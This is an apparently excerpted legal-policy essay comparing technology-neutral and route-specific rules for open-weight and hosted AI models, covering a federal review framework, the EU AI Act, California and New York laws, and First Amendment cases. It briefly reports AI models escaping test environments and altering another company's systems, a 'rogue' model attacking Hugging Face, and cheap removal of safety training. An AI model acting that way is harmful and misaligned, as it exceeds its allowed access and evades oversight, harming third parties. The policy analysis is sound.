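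The reported definition also leaves some models hard to classify. Officials had not explained what "state of the art" or "national security risk" meant. It is also unclear whether the definition covers a model that its developer hosts now and plans to publish in three months. If an intention to publish is enough for an exemption, a developer could avoid review by announcing that it plans to publish.

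The exclusion may not be permanent. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 5 August that officials were considering adding open-weight models and had told the companies so. Because the framework is secret, the public would learn of a change only if officials announced it or someone at a company disclosed it.

### Mark MacCarthy's case against the exclusion

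Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, made the fullest case against the exclusion in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). He argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they later publish the weights, which he regards as a separate business decision. He opposes a general ban on open-weight models. He attributes the exemption partly to Nvidia and a group called the Little Tech Association, which campaigned against such a ban because some officials wanted to restrict Chinese open models, and he thinks they won more than they needed.

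MacCarthy's main example is Meta's Muse Spark. Irregular, a testing company, misconfigured the system for a cybersecurity test of version 1.1, a closed model, and the model reached the internet and altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, about four weeks after it had opened the model to the public through an API. It planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. Under the reported framework, version 1.1 could have qualified for review but 1.2 could not, even if it behaved identically, which MacCarthy thinks makes no sense.

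The example is effective because the same developer made both models and they are presumably similar, so the planned release is the main difference. It doesn't prove that a review would have helped. Irregular's mistake gave the model internet access, and a government tester might not have made that mistake. Muse Spark might also have fallen short of "state of the art", however officials define it.

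Muse Spark also illustrates the danger of accidents, which gets less attention than misuse in arguments about open weights. The model did damage while carrying out a test, without anyone misusing it, and a business that downloads version 1.2 for ordinary work could have the same kind of accident. MacCarthy adds that researchers saw the open-weight Kimi K3 escape from its test environment too, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems. Customers who want a model to behave safely have no reason to remove its safeguards, so testing and correcting it before release would protect them even if criminals removed all the safeguards from their own copies.

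MacCarthy considers the review voluntary only in name, because the government can threaten an uncooperative company with export controls. The June directive gives companies that sell access to hosted models good reason to take that threat seriously. A developer that has published its model's weights has less to fear, because export rules generally don't apply to published weights.

### The reasons for leaving open weights out

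The case for review before release is stronger for open weights than for hosted models, because nobody can recall published weights. A review after release would come too late to stop copies from spreading, but the framework provides for review beforehand, while the developer still has the only copy. With a hosted model, mistakes can be corrected. Anthropic could switch Fable back on when the government changed its mind, and could have switched it off if officials had wrongly cleared it. BIS applied similar reasoning to closed weights in 2025, when it planned to refuse most exports because even one leak could be permanent.

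A voluntary review still couldn't stop a developer from releasing a model that officials found dangerous. They could only try to persuade the developer to wait or to keep the weights private. Their formal powers are just as limited for hosted models, but they have more ways to put pressure on the developer after release.

The second objection is that people can remove the safeguards officials have tested. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model that had no safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, though this doesn't show that the instructions would have worked.

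MacCarthy responds that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models through fine-tuning and distillation, and that nobody takes this as a reason to drop them. He is right that a safeguard can be worth having even if some people get around it. But the comparison is weaker than he suggests, because a provider can catch a customer who uses fine-tuning to remove safeguards, and distillation leaves the original model's safeguards in place.

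Officials don't have to test a model's safeguards. The executive order calls for measuring hacking ability, which they can do with the safeguards switched off, as CAISI did with American hosted models and OpenAI did with gpt-oss. These results stay useful after release because they describe what an attacker may be able to do with the weights. The plan to give trusted partners early access would also work well for open models. Hospitals and banks could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before everyone else could download it. This early access matters more for open models because nobody can cut off an attacker after release.

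Another reason for the exclusion is that many open-weight developers are small. A start-up might struggle to provide secure storage and detailed logs, and a delay of up to 30 days puts it at a disadvantage when rivals publish strong models about once a month, as Z.ai and Moonshot did in the summer of 2026. A capability threshold would solve much of this problem, because few small companies can afford to train a model that reaches it. The government could supply secure machines to those that can. The exclusion may not even help small developers. According to Nolan, some open-source companies fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government appears to have approved, and they don't know whether they could submit their own models.

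The objection about foreign developers is the hardest to answer. The leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which are unlikely to submit unreleased models to a review run partly by American intelligence officials. Extending the framework to open weights could slow Meta and Nvidia while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot carried on as before. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration left out open weights because it wanted more American open-weight models to compete with the Chinese models.

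MacCarthy agrees that developers and customers beyond the reach of American law are the real enforcement problem, and looks to market access and cooperation with China for a remedy. Even without such a remedy, the objection supports a narrower exemption than the framework reportedly contains. Officials can't make Moonshot take part, but that is no reason to turn away Meta, whose models they could review. They can also learn something about foreign models without the developer's help, as CAISI did when it tested Kimi K3 shortly before the weights were due. That test gave defenders only a few days' notice, and the approach wouldn't work if a company published the weights when it launched the model.

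A better argument for the exclusion is that open models lag behind hosted ones. If the best open-weight models are several months behind, officials will usually have already reviewed a hosted model with similar abilities, and defenders will have had time to prepare. BIS reasoned similarly in 2025, when it noted that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. For warning defenders about new capabilities, the gap in the framework is therefore only partial, and probably small while the lag lasts.

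But open models can lag on average without lagging in every skill, and officials can judge only roughly from a hosted model's abilities what a different model will do. The argument fails completely if a developer publishes the weights of a model that is ahead of every hosted one in some dangerous skill, because the framework would then leave out the release that defenders most needed to know about. A capability threshold would cover that release without burdening weaker open models.

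## Technology-neutral and route-specific rules compared

A route-specific rule treats a model differently depending on how people can access it, as the reported federal review framework does. A technology-neutral rule depends on capability, risk or outcome instead. A neutral rule can avoid underinclusiveness because it covers every access route. But if it includes a duty that developers can't meet for downloaded weights, it in effect bans open weights.

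### Three meanings of neutrality

Technology neutrality became a slogan of internet policy in the 1990s. The Clinton administration's *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* (1997) called for rules that would "neither require nor assume a particular technology" and would not hinder future ones. The European Union gave its telecoms regulators similar instructions in 2002.

People use "technology-neutral" to mean at least three things. A rule has neutral wording if its text doesn't single out a technique or route. It has a neutral effect if people who use different techniques can comply about equally easily. It is durable if it still makes sense after the techniques change. A duty to log every request made to a model has neutral wording but not a neutral effect, because a developer that publishes weights never receives the requests. A law based on the number of calculations used in training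 treats hosted and open-weight models alike, but it may not be durable, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer calculations.

The Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops distinguished several such aims in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006) and concluded that neutrality is a sensible starting point rather than a principle to follow everywhere. One difficulty is that durability conflicts with legal certainty. A duty to take "reasonable care" could last for decades, but a developer can't tell from it which tests to run.

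Chris Reed, a professor of electronic commerce law, drew a different set of distinctions in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007). Some laws are indifferent to technology because they regulate behaviour, as a law against fraud does. Others concern one technology but don't favour any way of building it. Reed called a law "potentially neutral" if it favours some designs but lets people adapt the others until they comply. A logging duty is potentially neutral between two hosted services, because a service that doesn't keep logs can start keeping them. The duty isn't even potentially neutral towards open weights. A developer could comply by making users connect to its servers, but they would then no longer be free to run and modify the model themselves.

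In *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), the American law professor Paul Ohm argued that a law tied to one technology has the advantage of going out of date, because the legislature then has to debate the next technology. A neutral surveillance law gives the police power over each new invention without a new vote. American police, for instance, have long been able to record the numbers a telephone dials more easily than they can listen to the call. In 2001 Congress extended that power to addressing information on the internet, which can reveal far more about a person than a telephone number does. A neutral AI law would similarly apply to access routes not yet invented, which would close gaps in advance but might also burden a route that turns out to be harmless.

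Brad Greenberg criticised neutrality in copyright law in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016), partly because legislators can't foresee what later technologies will do. Congress had tried to make the 1976 Copyright Act cover every device "now known or later developed". Aereo later gave each subscriber a tiny antenna for watching broadcast television over the internet, and argued that it was only renting out equipment. In 2014 the US Supreme Court held, over three dissents, that the Act covered Aereo because it closely resembled a cable company. The Act's neutral wording had not settled whether the new route was equivalent to the old one, so judges had to decide.

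### A duty to test and a duty to monitor

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is good at finding flaws in software. It wants to offer the model as a hosted service, sell fine-tuning access and publish the weights. A law places two duties on anyone who makes a model available to the public:

- Before release, test how much the model could help an attacker, and report the results to a regulator.
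- After release, monitor how people use the model, and cut off anyone who misuses it.

The developer can carry out the testing whichever release route it chooses, because it holds the only copy of the model until release. But if it plans to offer the weights for download, it should also test a version with refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

The developer can monitor the hosted service and the fine-tuning customers, but nobody can monitor people who run the model on their own machines. The developer can therefore meet the monitoring requirement only by not publishing the weights, even if the model is good at nothing except translation. The law would in effect ban open weights, even if legislators meant only to require monitoring.

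They could avoid this by confining the monitoring duty to hosted models and fine-tuning services, but attackers could then switch to downloaded models, which no one would have to monitor. Suppose, using invented figures, that without any law attackers would cause 60 units of harm a year with the hosted model and 40 with the download. Monitoring stops half of the hosted harm, or 30 units. If a download is available, half of the stopped users switch to it and are 80% as successful as before, which adds back 12 units. If no download is available, half of the attackers who would have used it turn to the hosted model instead. Monitoring stops half of what they attempt there, so 10 of the 40 units remain.

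| Monitoring duty | What people can download | Harm stopped at first | Harm that returns | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted models only | The developer's model | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Every route | Nothing comparable | 70 | 10 | 60 |
| Every route | An equally good foreign model | 70 | 52 | 18 |

The neutral duty more than triples the benefit if it keeps comparable models off the internet. If a foreign developer has published an equally good model, all the harm done through downloads continues and the neutral duty achieves no more than the route-specific one, but researchers and businesses still lose the domestic model.

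Testing isn't perfectly neutral in its effect either. So far the developer only has to report the results. If the law also banned the release of models that failed, the provider of a hosted model could pass by adding filters, but the developer of an open-weight model would have to rely on safeguards that users can remove, so fewer open-weight models would pass. The harmless translation model would still pass on every route, so the rule would restrict open weights only where the capability is dangerous.

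### The EU AI Act

Many legal frameworks don't yet distinguish open-weight models from others, and Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) describes the EU AI Act as a notable exception. The Act normally requires the provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation for regulators and give information to businesses that build on the model. A provider is exempt from both duties if it releases the model "under a free and open-source licence" and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use. The provider must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data.

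In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interpreted the exemption narrowly. A licence does not qualify if it permits only research or requires very large companies to ask for separate permission. Some well-known open-weight models are therefore not exempt.

This partial exemption creates little opportunity for misuse. Missing paperwork doesn't help an attacker, and a public release already gives other businesses much of the information they need.

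The exemption also does not cover the most capable models, which the Act calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risks." The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also add a model below that threshold based on other evidence, such as its benchmark results or number of users. Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to defeat their safeguards, and must reduce any serious risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

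All of these duties apply however a developer releases its model, but the developer of an open-weight model can report only the incidents it hears about. According to Özcan and colleagues, the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act acknowledges that open-weight models are difficult to monitor after release, and encourages their developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. Özcan and colleagues worried that enforcement could produce a "two-tier system", in which closed models faced rigorous scrutiny and equally capable open-weight ones faced very little. They wanted the EU's model evaluators to develop methods specifically for open weights.

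The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. An order to withdraw would end public access to a hosted model but leave existing copies of an open-weight model in use. The neutral wording leaves this gap because the Commission can use its power only after release, so a developer can publish weights and later find that it can't fully obey an order. If developers had to guarantee before release that they could recall every copy, the rule would effectively ban publishing weights.

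Gomes noticed a larger gap in how the EU treats people who modify models. Under the 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold is 10²⁵. Removing safeguards takes far less. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for less than $200. At $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, $200 buys about 1.4 × 10²⁰ calculations, roughly 1/70,000 of the threshold in this example.

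The one-third guideline treats harmless and dangerous small modifications alike. It does spare the thousands of businesses that adapt models for ordinary purposes, and a criminal who removes safeguards would probably not register as a provider even if required to.

### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the next month, handled modifications in almost the opposite way. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to assess whether a model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

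Under the bill, a company that fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the modified copy generally counted as a "covered model derivative". The original developer had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm, and could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would cause such harm.

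For a model at the 10²⁶ threshold, SB 1047 and the EU guideline set nearly the same threshold for modifiers, since a third of 10²⁶ is about 3.3 × 10²⁵. But they treat modifications below that threshold very differently. In the EU, a small modification usually makes nobody new responsible. SB 1047 would have required the original developer to consider such modifications before releasing the model. This would have closed the gap, but it would have been a much greater burden for open weights, because a developer that publishes them has to anticipate what strangers will do.

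This would have come closer to a ban for some models than for others. A developer could have published a large model that was poor at everything dangerous, because no cheap modification would make it capable of causing mass casualties. If a model had a seriously dangerous capability and its safeguards could be removed, "reasonable care" might well have meant keeping the weights private.

The drafters took more care over shutdown. Developers had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training, which could have ruled out open weights altogether if it had applied to every copy. The final text limited the requirement to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer", which excluded copies on other people's machines. This made compliance feasible, but it meant that downloaded copies could keep running in an emergency. The same question of which copies to cover will arise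 for the "kill switch" that some members of Congress proposed in July 2026, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*.

Newsom objected that the bill was underinclusive for a different reason. He wrote in his veto message that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" and that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. His criticism of the thresholds was fair, but the veto meant that the bill would not cover the large models either.

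### The state laws that followed

After the veto, state legislators shifted from liability towards transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on the most capable models. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute compares the three laws and argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

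California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model when they "deploy" it. The law defines this as making the model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Hosted customers use a model, fine-tuning customers modify it, and people who download weights copy it, so the definition covers all three routes. The definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so a developer can hire outside testers without triggering the duty to publish.

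SB 53 also requires the largest developers to publish a framework on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from their internal use of models. They must describe how they protect "unreleased model weights" from theft. Without the word "unreleased", a developer of open weights might have seemed to be breaking its own security commitments. The law contains no general duty to monitor users or recall copies, so an open-weight developer can comply about as easily as a provider of hosted models.

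SB 53 achieves this even coverage partly by requiring little of developers. Brookings describes California as choosing disclosure over restrictions on capability. A developer could publish dangerous weights if it honestly described its risk assessment and followed its own framework. In the earlier formula's terms, the law covers most of the harm from the largest developers' models (*a*) but may stop only a small share of it (*e*).

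New York's RAISE Act originally went further on distillation. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of over $100 million, or one distilled from such a model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. But it placed duties only on developers that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models, so a small company could have distilled one without being covered.

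The amendments to the RAISE Act appear to have removed the distillation clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and according to KPMG, the amendments were meant to align it with California's law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* reports that the two laws now have largely the same scope. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* defines a frontier model in California, New York and Illinois as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and mentions no separate test for distilled models.

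Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train a student model on the outputs of a leading hosted model. At the chip speed and price assumed above, that costs about $28 million. The student would easily have met New York's original definition, but it falls well short of the present one, however much of the hosted model's capabilities it has acquired. Aligning the state laws simplified compliance for developers but reopened one of the few gaps a legislature had tried to close.

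Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, closely follows the other two (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)). Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of whether each large developer is following its own safety framework. Developers can also meet this duty on every access route, because auditors examine the developer's conduct rather than its users'. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its main duties, including the audits, begin a year later (National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*).

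The table summarises how the laws treat open weights and modified models.

| Law | Open-weight release | Small modification by somebody else | Withdrawal after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk | The modifier has no provider duties | The Commission can order it, but existing copies remain |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Covered like any other release | The original developer had to take reasonable care in advance | Shutdown only of copies the developer controls |
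| SB 53 | Covered as "copying" | The modifier has no frontier-developer duties | No duty |
| RAISE Act (amended) and SB 315 | Largely as in SB 53 | Largely as in SB 53 | No general duty |

### What the thresholds leave out

A law that treats every access route alike can still fail to cover a dangerous model because the model cost too little to train or its developer is too small. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes the difficulty of defining a frontier model broadly enough to cover models that could do serious damage without burdening fairly harmless ones.

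Computing power is attractive as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins. But open-weight developers have been especially good at economising on it. Moonshot reported that Kimi K2, released in July 2025, used 32 billion of its weights at a time and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. A standard estimate of training calculations is

6 × (weights in use) × (training tokens)

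which for Kimi K2 gives about 3 × 10²⁴. Kimi K2.5, which led the open-weight models in Epoch AI's table in January 2026, came from training K2 on roughly as many tokens again. Its total was therefore around 6 × 10²⁴, without counting a later stage of training. That is below the EU's presumption of systemic risk and less than a tenth of the American states' threshold.

Only a handful of models now exceed the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, but Mondaq reports projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As efficiency improves, the threshold may cover many unremarkable models and miss some dangerous ones. For this reason, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* treats computing power as a first indicator and would let tests for dangerous capabilities put a model in a stricter category.

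All three state laws also reserve their heaviest duties for developers whose annual revenue, with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. This protects start-ups from the cost of audits and paperwork. A revenue threshold makes some sense for hosted models, because a provider with little revenue probably has fewer paying customers who could misuse its model. It makes much less sense for open weights, because developers give them away, and a company with $50 million in revenue could publish a model that millions of people download.

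A capability threshold would fit the law's purpose better, but a model's capabilities aren't known until someone tests it, so the law would still need a simple way to decide which models to test. It could require a first round of tests for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and let a regulator add models below that threshold, as the European Commission can. This would make the definition less predictable for developers but less likely to become outdated.

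### The dispute over openness in 2026

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 set off a public argument over these drafting questions. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other technology companies published an open letter against restricting open weights (reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell hosted models, signed a few days later.

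The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that closed models are not inherently safe either, because attackers can breach them and outsiders can't see when they fail. They also argue that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure, that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that open weights let many teams look for faults. They therefore want governments to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to demonstrated harms.

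An episode that same month supports their point about defenders. Hugging Face said it had to use a Chinese open-weight model when a rogue OpenAI model attacked it, because closed models restrict cybersecurity work (CNA). This shows that restrictions on hosted models can hurt defenders, but it doesn't show that open weights help defenders more than attackers overall. A hosted provider could also give verified defenders fuller access.

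Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, declined to sign and explained why a few days later. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and considered those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop misuse, because the ban would apply to legitimate businesses and criminals are unlikely to be among them. He proposed that "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed" should undergo mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, with less capable models exempt. He wanted the tests to establish whether open weights are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger. He also thought the testing would have to be global, which would require China's cooperation.

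Amodei disputed the letter's optimism about defence. He argued that a capable model might quickly help somebody use widely available materials to turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years. The signatories' comparison with open-source software is weaker in biology, because programmers can fix faulty code much faster than a government can vaccinate a population.

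Anthropic's critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety to protect its business of selling closed models (Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*). The company has an interest in the outcome, as do Nvidia, which sells the chips people run open-weight models on, and the software companies that want cheaper models. The proposal is neutral between access routes as long as it requires only testing. Amodei did not specify what should happen to a model that does badly on the tests. If it could not go on sale until its safeguards resisted removal, few highly capable open-weight models would pass with current methods, and his opponents would have good reason to call the rule a restriction on openness.

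The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents companies that build products on both open and closed models, prefers that governments regulate the people who use them. In BSA's *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026), published in August, its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, asked governments to "tie responsibility to conduct, not release" and to keep federal purchasing neutral. In her view, responsibility should depend on how an organisation deploys and governs a system, not on how the underlying model became available. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports BSA's appeal of December 2026, which stressed lower costs for businesses across the economy.

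This is the kind of neutrality Reed found in laws that regulate behaviour. It works well for a hospital or bank that can be held to account, but less well for misuse. An attacker already breaking hacking laws won't be deterred by a duty to govern AI responsibly, and a developer that publishes a dangerous model would have no duty under a rule aimed only at the people who deploy it.

Others think the permanence of a release justifies stricter rules for open weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would let anyone download models of limited ability but keep the weights of the most capable ones off the internet. It argues that testing the original model reveals little about the modified versions people make from it, which nobody has to test. Özcan and colleagues also want openness to depend on demonstrated safety, though they see this as a way to make more open releases possible.

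A simple calculation shows how permanence can matter even under a neutral standard. Suppose a new model would bring benefits worth 40 units, and there is a 5% chance that it has a serious danger nobody has found. If it does, the harm would be 1,000 units with open weights but only 50 with a hosted model, which the provider would withdraw. The expected value of releasing it is

- 40 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −10 with open weights
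- 40 − 0.05 × 50 = 37.5 as a hosted model

A regulator who approved every release with a positive expected value would allow the hosted model and refuse the download, applying the same standard to both. If six more months of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous but reduce the benefits to 30, waiting and then publishing only a safe model would be worth 0.95 × 30, or 28.5. But if an equally dangerous model were already available for download, publishing this one would add little risk, and the regulator should allow it immediately. All these figures are invented, and the two camps disagree largely about what the real figures are.

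The permanence of an open-weight release is therefore a good reason for more caution at a given level of danger, but it doesn't justify restricting open weights that add no danger. A route-specific rule can also be designed to encourage openness. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving leading developers antitrust protection, so they can cooperate against distillation, if they agree to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

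OpenAI signed the industry letter and also endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which applies to both open weights and hosted models. It evidently doesn't consider a technology-neutral duty to disclose and submit to audits a premature restriction. There is more room for agreement on such duties than one would expect from the argument about bans.

### When each kind of rule works better

A neutral rule works better when developers can comply with it on every route. This usually means duties they can carry out before release, such as testing, publishing a risk assessment, securing unreleased weights and undergoing an audit. Making these duties depend on the planned route would only let a developer avoid them by choosing a different one. Neutrality is also more valuable when routes are nearly equivalent for the harm in question, because users can then switch easily.

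A route-specific rule works better when the duty depends on continuing control, as monitoring, identity checks and withdrawal do. Confining these duties to businesses that have such control avoids accidentally banning open-weight releases. The remaining gap is tolerable if open-weight models are much less capable of the harm than hosted ones, or if developers the law can't reach already offer comparable models, in which case a ban would achieve little. The gap is much harder to accept when a domestic developer is about to publish a dangerous capability that nobody can yet download.

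Legislators who want to prevent the release of a dangerous open-weight model should do so explicitly, by setting a capability threshold and giving a reason, such as that released weights cannot be recalled. They would then have to defend the restriction against the benefits it gives up, and it would not cover harmless open-weight models. A general duty to monitor users would ban both dangerous and harmless open-weight models, because developers cannot monitor people who run the weights themselves.

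## Underinclusiveness as a constitutional objection in the United States

The First Amendment forbids the government from abridging the freedom of speech. If publishing model weights counts as speech, a developer who needed a licence to publish them could challenge the licensing law in court and cite its gaps as evidence against it. The same gaps would hardly matter if the law regulated an ordinary business activity.

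### Why a gap counts for more in a speech case

When a law regulates business, judges usually ask only whether a reasonable legislature could have thought the law would serve a legitimate purpose. The Supreme Court applied this test, called rational-basis review, in *Railway Express* and *Lee Optical* and upheld both laws despite their gaps.

Courts examine laws that restrict speech more closely. They generally apply intermediate scrutiny when a law burdens speech for reasons unrelated to its content. The government must then show that the law furthers an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, but the law need not be the least restrictive option. Courts generally apply strict scrutiny when a law restricts speech because of its content. The government then needs a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it, and it usually loses. Under both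 kinds of scrutiny the government has to justify the law, whereas under rational-basis review the challenger has to show that the law is unreasonable.

A gap can weaken the government's justification in two ways. It can suggest pretext, because a government that really cared about the harm would probably not have left so much of it alone. It can also suggest that the law is ineffective and so restricts speech for little public benefit. In the earlier formula, when *d* · *s* is close to 1, a restriction achieves almost nothing but burdens speech just as much.

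The U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Ladue v. Gilleo* (1994) explains why judges worry about laws that restrict too little speech. Ladue, a suburb of St. Louis, banned signs to prevent visual clutter but made ten exemptions, including for-sale signs and signs for churches and shops. Margaret Gilleo broke the ban by putting a small sign reading "For Peace in the Gulf" in an upstairs window. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that an exemption may be an attempt to favor one side of a public debate. Exemptions may also "diminish the credibility of the government's rationale for restricting speech". By allowing for-sale signs, Ladue had conceded that some messages were more important than preventing clutter.

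The Court unanimously struck down the ban because it prohibited too much speech. If the exemptions had been the ban's only fault, Ladue could have fixed it by repealing them, which would have silenced more people without helping Gilleo. Similarly, if a developer won a case against an AI law only because the law left out other access routes, the legislature might respond by restricting those routes too.

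Underinclusiveness decided the U.S. Supreme Court case *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). California had banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. Justice Antonin Scalia applied strict scrutiny because the law restricted the games for their content. The state relied on psychological studies, but any effects they found were small and no different from those of other violent media that California did not restrict, such as Saturday morning cartoons. Scalia called the law "wildly underinclusive" and thought that this was enough to defeat it. The underinclusiveness raised doubts about whether California was protecting children or merely disfavouring one kind of speaker. He also found it odd that a child could have the supposedly dangerous games as long as one parent approved.

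Scalia's comparison with cartoons is close to the test of functional equivalence. The gap in coverage defeated the law because the state's own evidence suggested that the regulated and unregulated media had the same effect on the same children. If games had been ten times as harmful as cartoons, California would have had an obvious reason to regulate games first.

An exemption is also less of a constitutional problem if it favours nobody. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, saw no threat to public debate when a city exempted time-and-temperature signs from its sign restrictions.

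### How much of a gap the Supreme Court tolerates

Since *Brown*, the Supreme Court has upheld three laws that restricted or burdened speech and had obvious gaps. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), a candidate for county judge had signed a letter asking for campaign donations. Florida's rules forbade this to protect public confidence in judges, but they let a candidate's campaign committee ask for the same money and let the candidate thank the donors in writing.

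The Supreme Court upheld Florida's ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money by five votes to four, even under strict scrutiny. Chief Justice John Roberts agreed that a gap in a law can show that its stated aim is a pretext or that the law does not serve that aim, but held that the First Amendment contains no "freestanding" rule against underinclusive laws. A state may address its most pressing concern without addressing the whole problem at once. Florida could reasonably think that a personal request from a candidate puts more pressure on a lawyer than a letter from the candidate's campaign committee.

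*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) concerned a federal law that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok or see it shut down in the United States. TikTok objected that other Chinese-owned companies, such as online shops, also collected Americans' personal data. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and used intermediate scrutiny. It held that Congress could single out TikTok because of its 170 million American users, the amount of data it collected and China's potential control over its owner. The government also wanted to prevent China from manipulating what people saw, which would have been a more doubtful justification under the First Amendment. The Court relied only on the concern about data collection, because it had no reason to think that Congress would have rejected the law without the other justification.

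In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that required websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The law didn't cover search engines or most social media, where a teenager can find the same material. A district judge had applied strict scrutiny and considered this gap a serious fault. The Supreme Court, over three dissents, applied intermediate scrutiny and thought it reasonable for Texas to start with the sites that specialised in such material. The case shows that the weight a court gives to underinclusiveness can depend heavily on the level of scrutiny.

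In all three cases the government could explain why the speech it regulated was worse than the speech it left alone, which California couldn't do in *Brown*. A legislature that regulates one access route to AI would need a similar explanation. The most promising one is that the routes differ in who can monitor and withdraw a model.

### The encryption cases

The nearest precedents come from the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption software much like a weapon and required a licence to export it. Posting a program on the internet counted as exporting it, but anyone could export the same program in a printed book. The rules restricted one route to a capability and left another open, as a rule on AI might.

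Philip Karn, an engineer, tested this distinction with Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which included the source code of several encryption programs. The State Department told him he could export the book freely but needed a licence to export a diskette containing the same code. He sued. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a federal district judge assumed that the code was speech and upheld the restriction under intermediate scrutiny, because the government was concerned with what the diskette could do, not with any opinion it expressed. The judge also rejected Karn's argument that treating the diskette and the book differently was irrational. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after responsibility for the rules had moved to the Commerce Department, and never ruled on the constitutional question.

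Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. The State Department refused permission for both his program and the academic paper describing it. The district judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, held that source code is speech, and found it irrational to treat the same material so differently on paper and on a computer. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit also ruled for Bernstein. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas as mathematicians use equations, and that officials had too much discretion over licences. The exemption for print did not reassure the panel, because the government had reserved the right to control printed code that people could easily scan.

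The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the judges never decided it. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2024) points out that the opinion therefore has no legal force, though other courts have often cited it. He also thinks people exaggerate what it established. In his view, it showed only that something can be code and still be speech, a much weaker claim than the slogan "code is speech".

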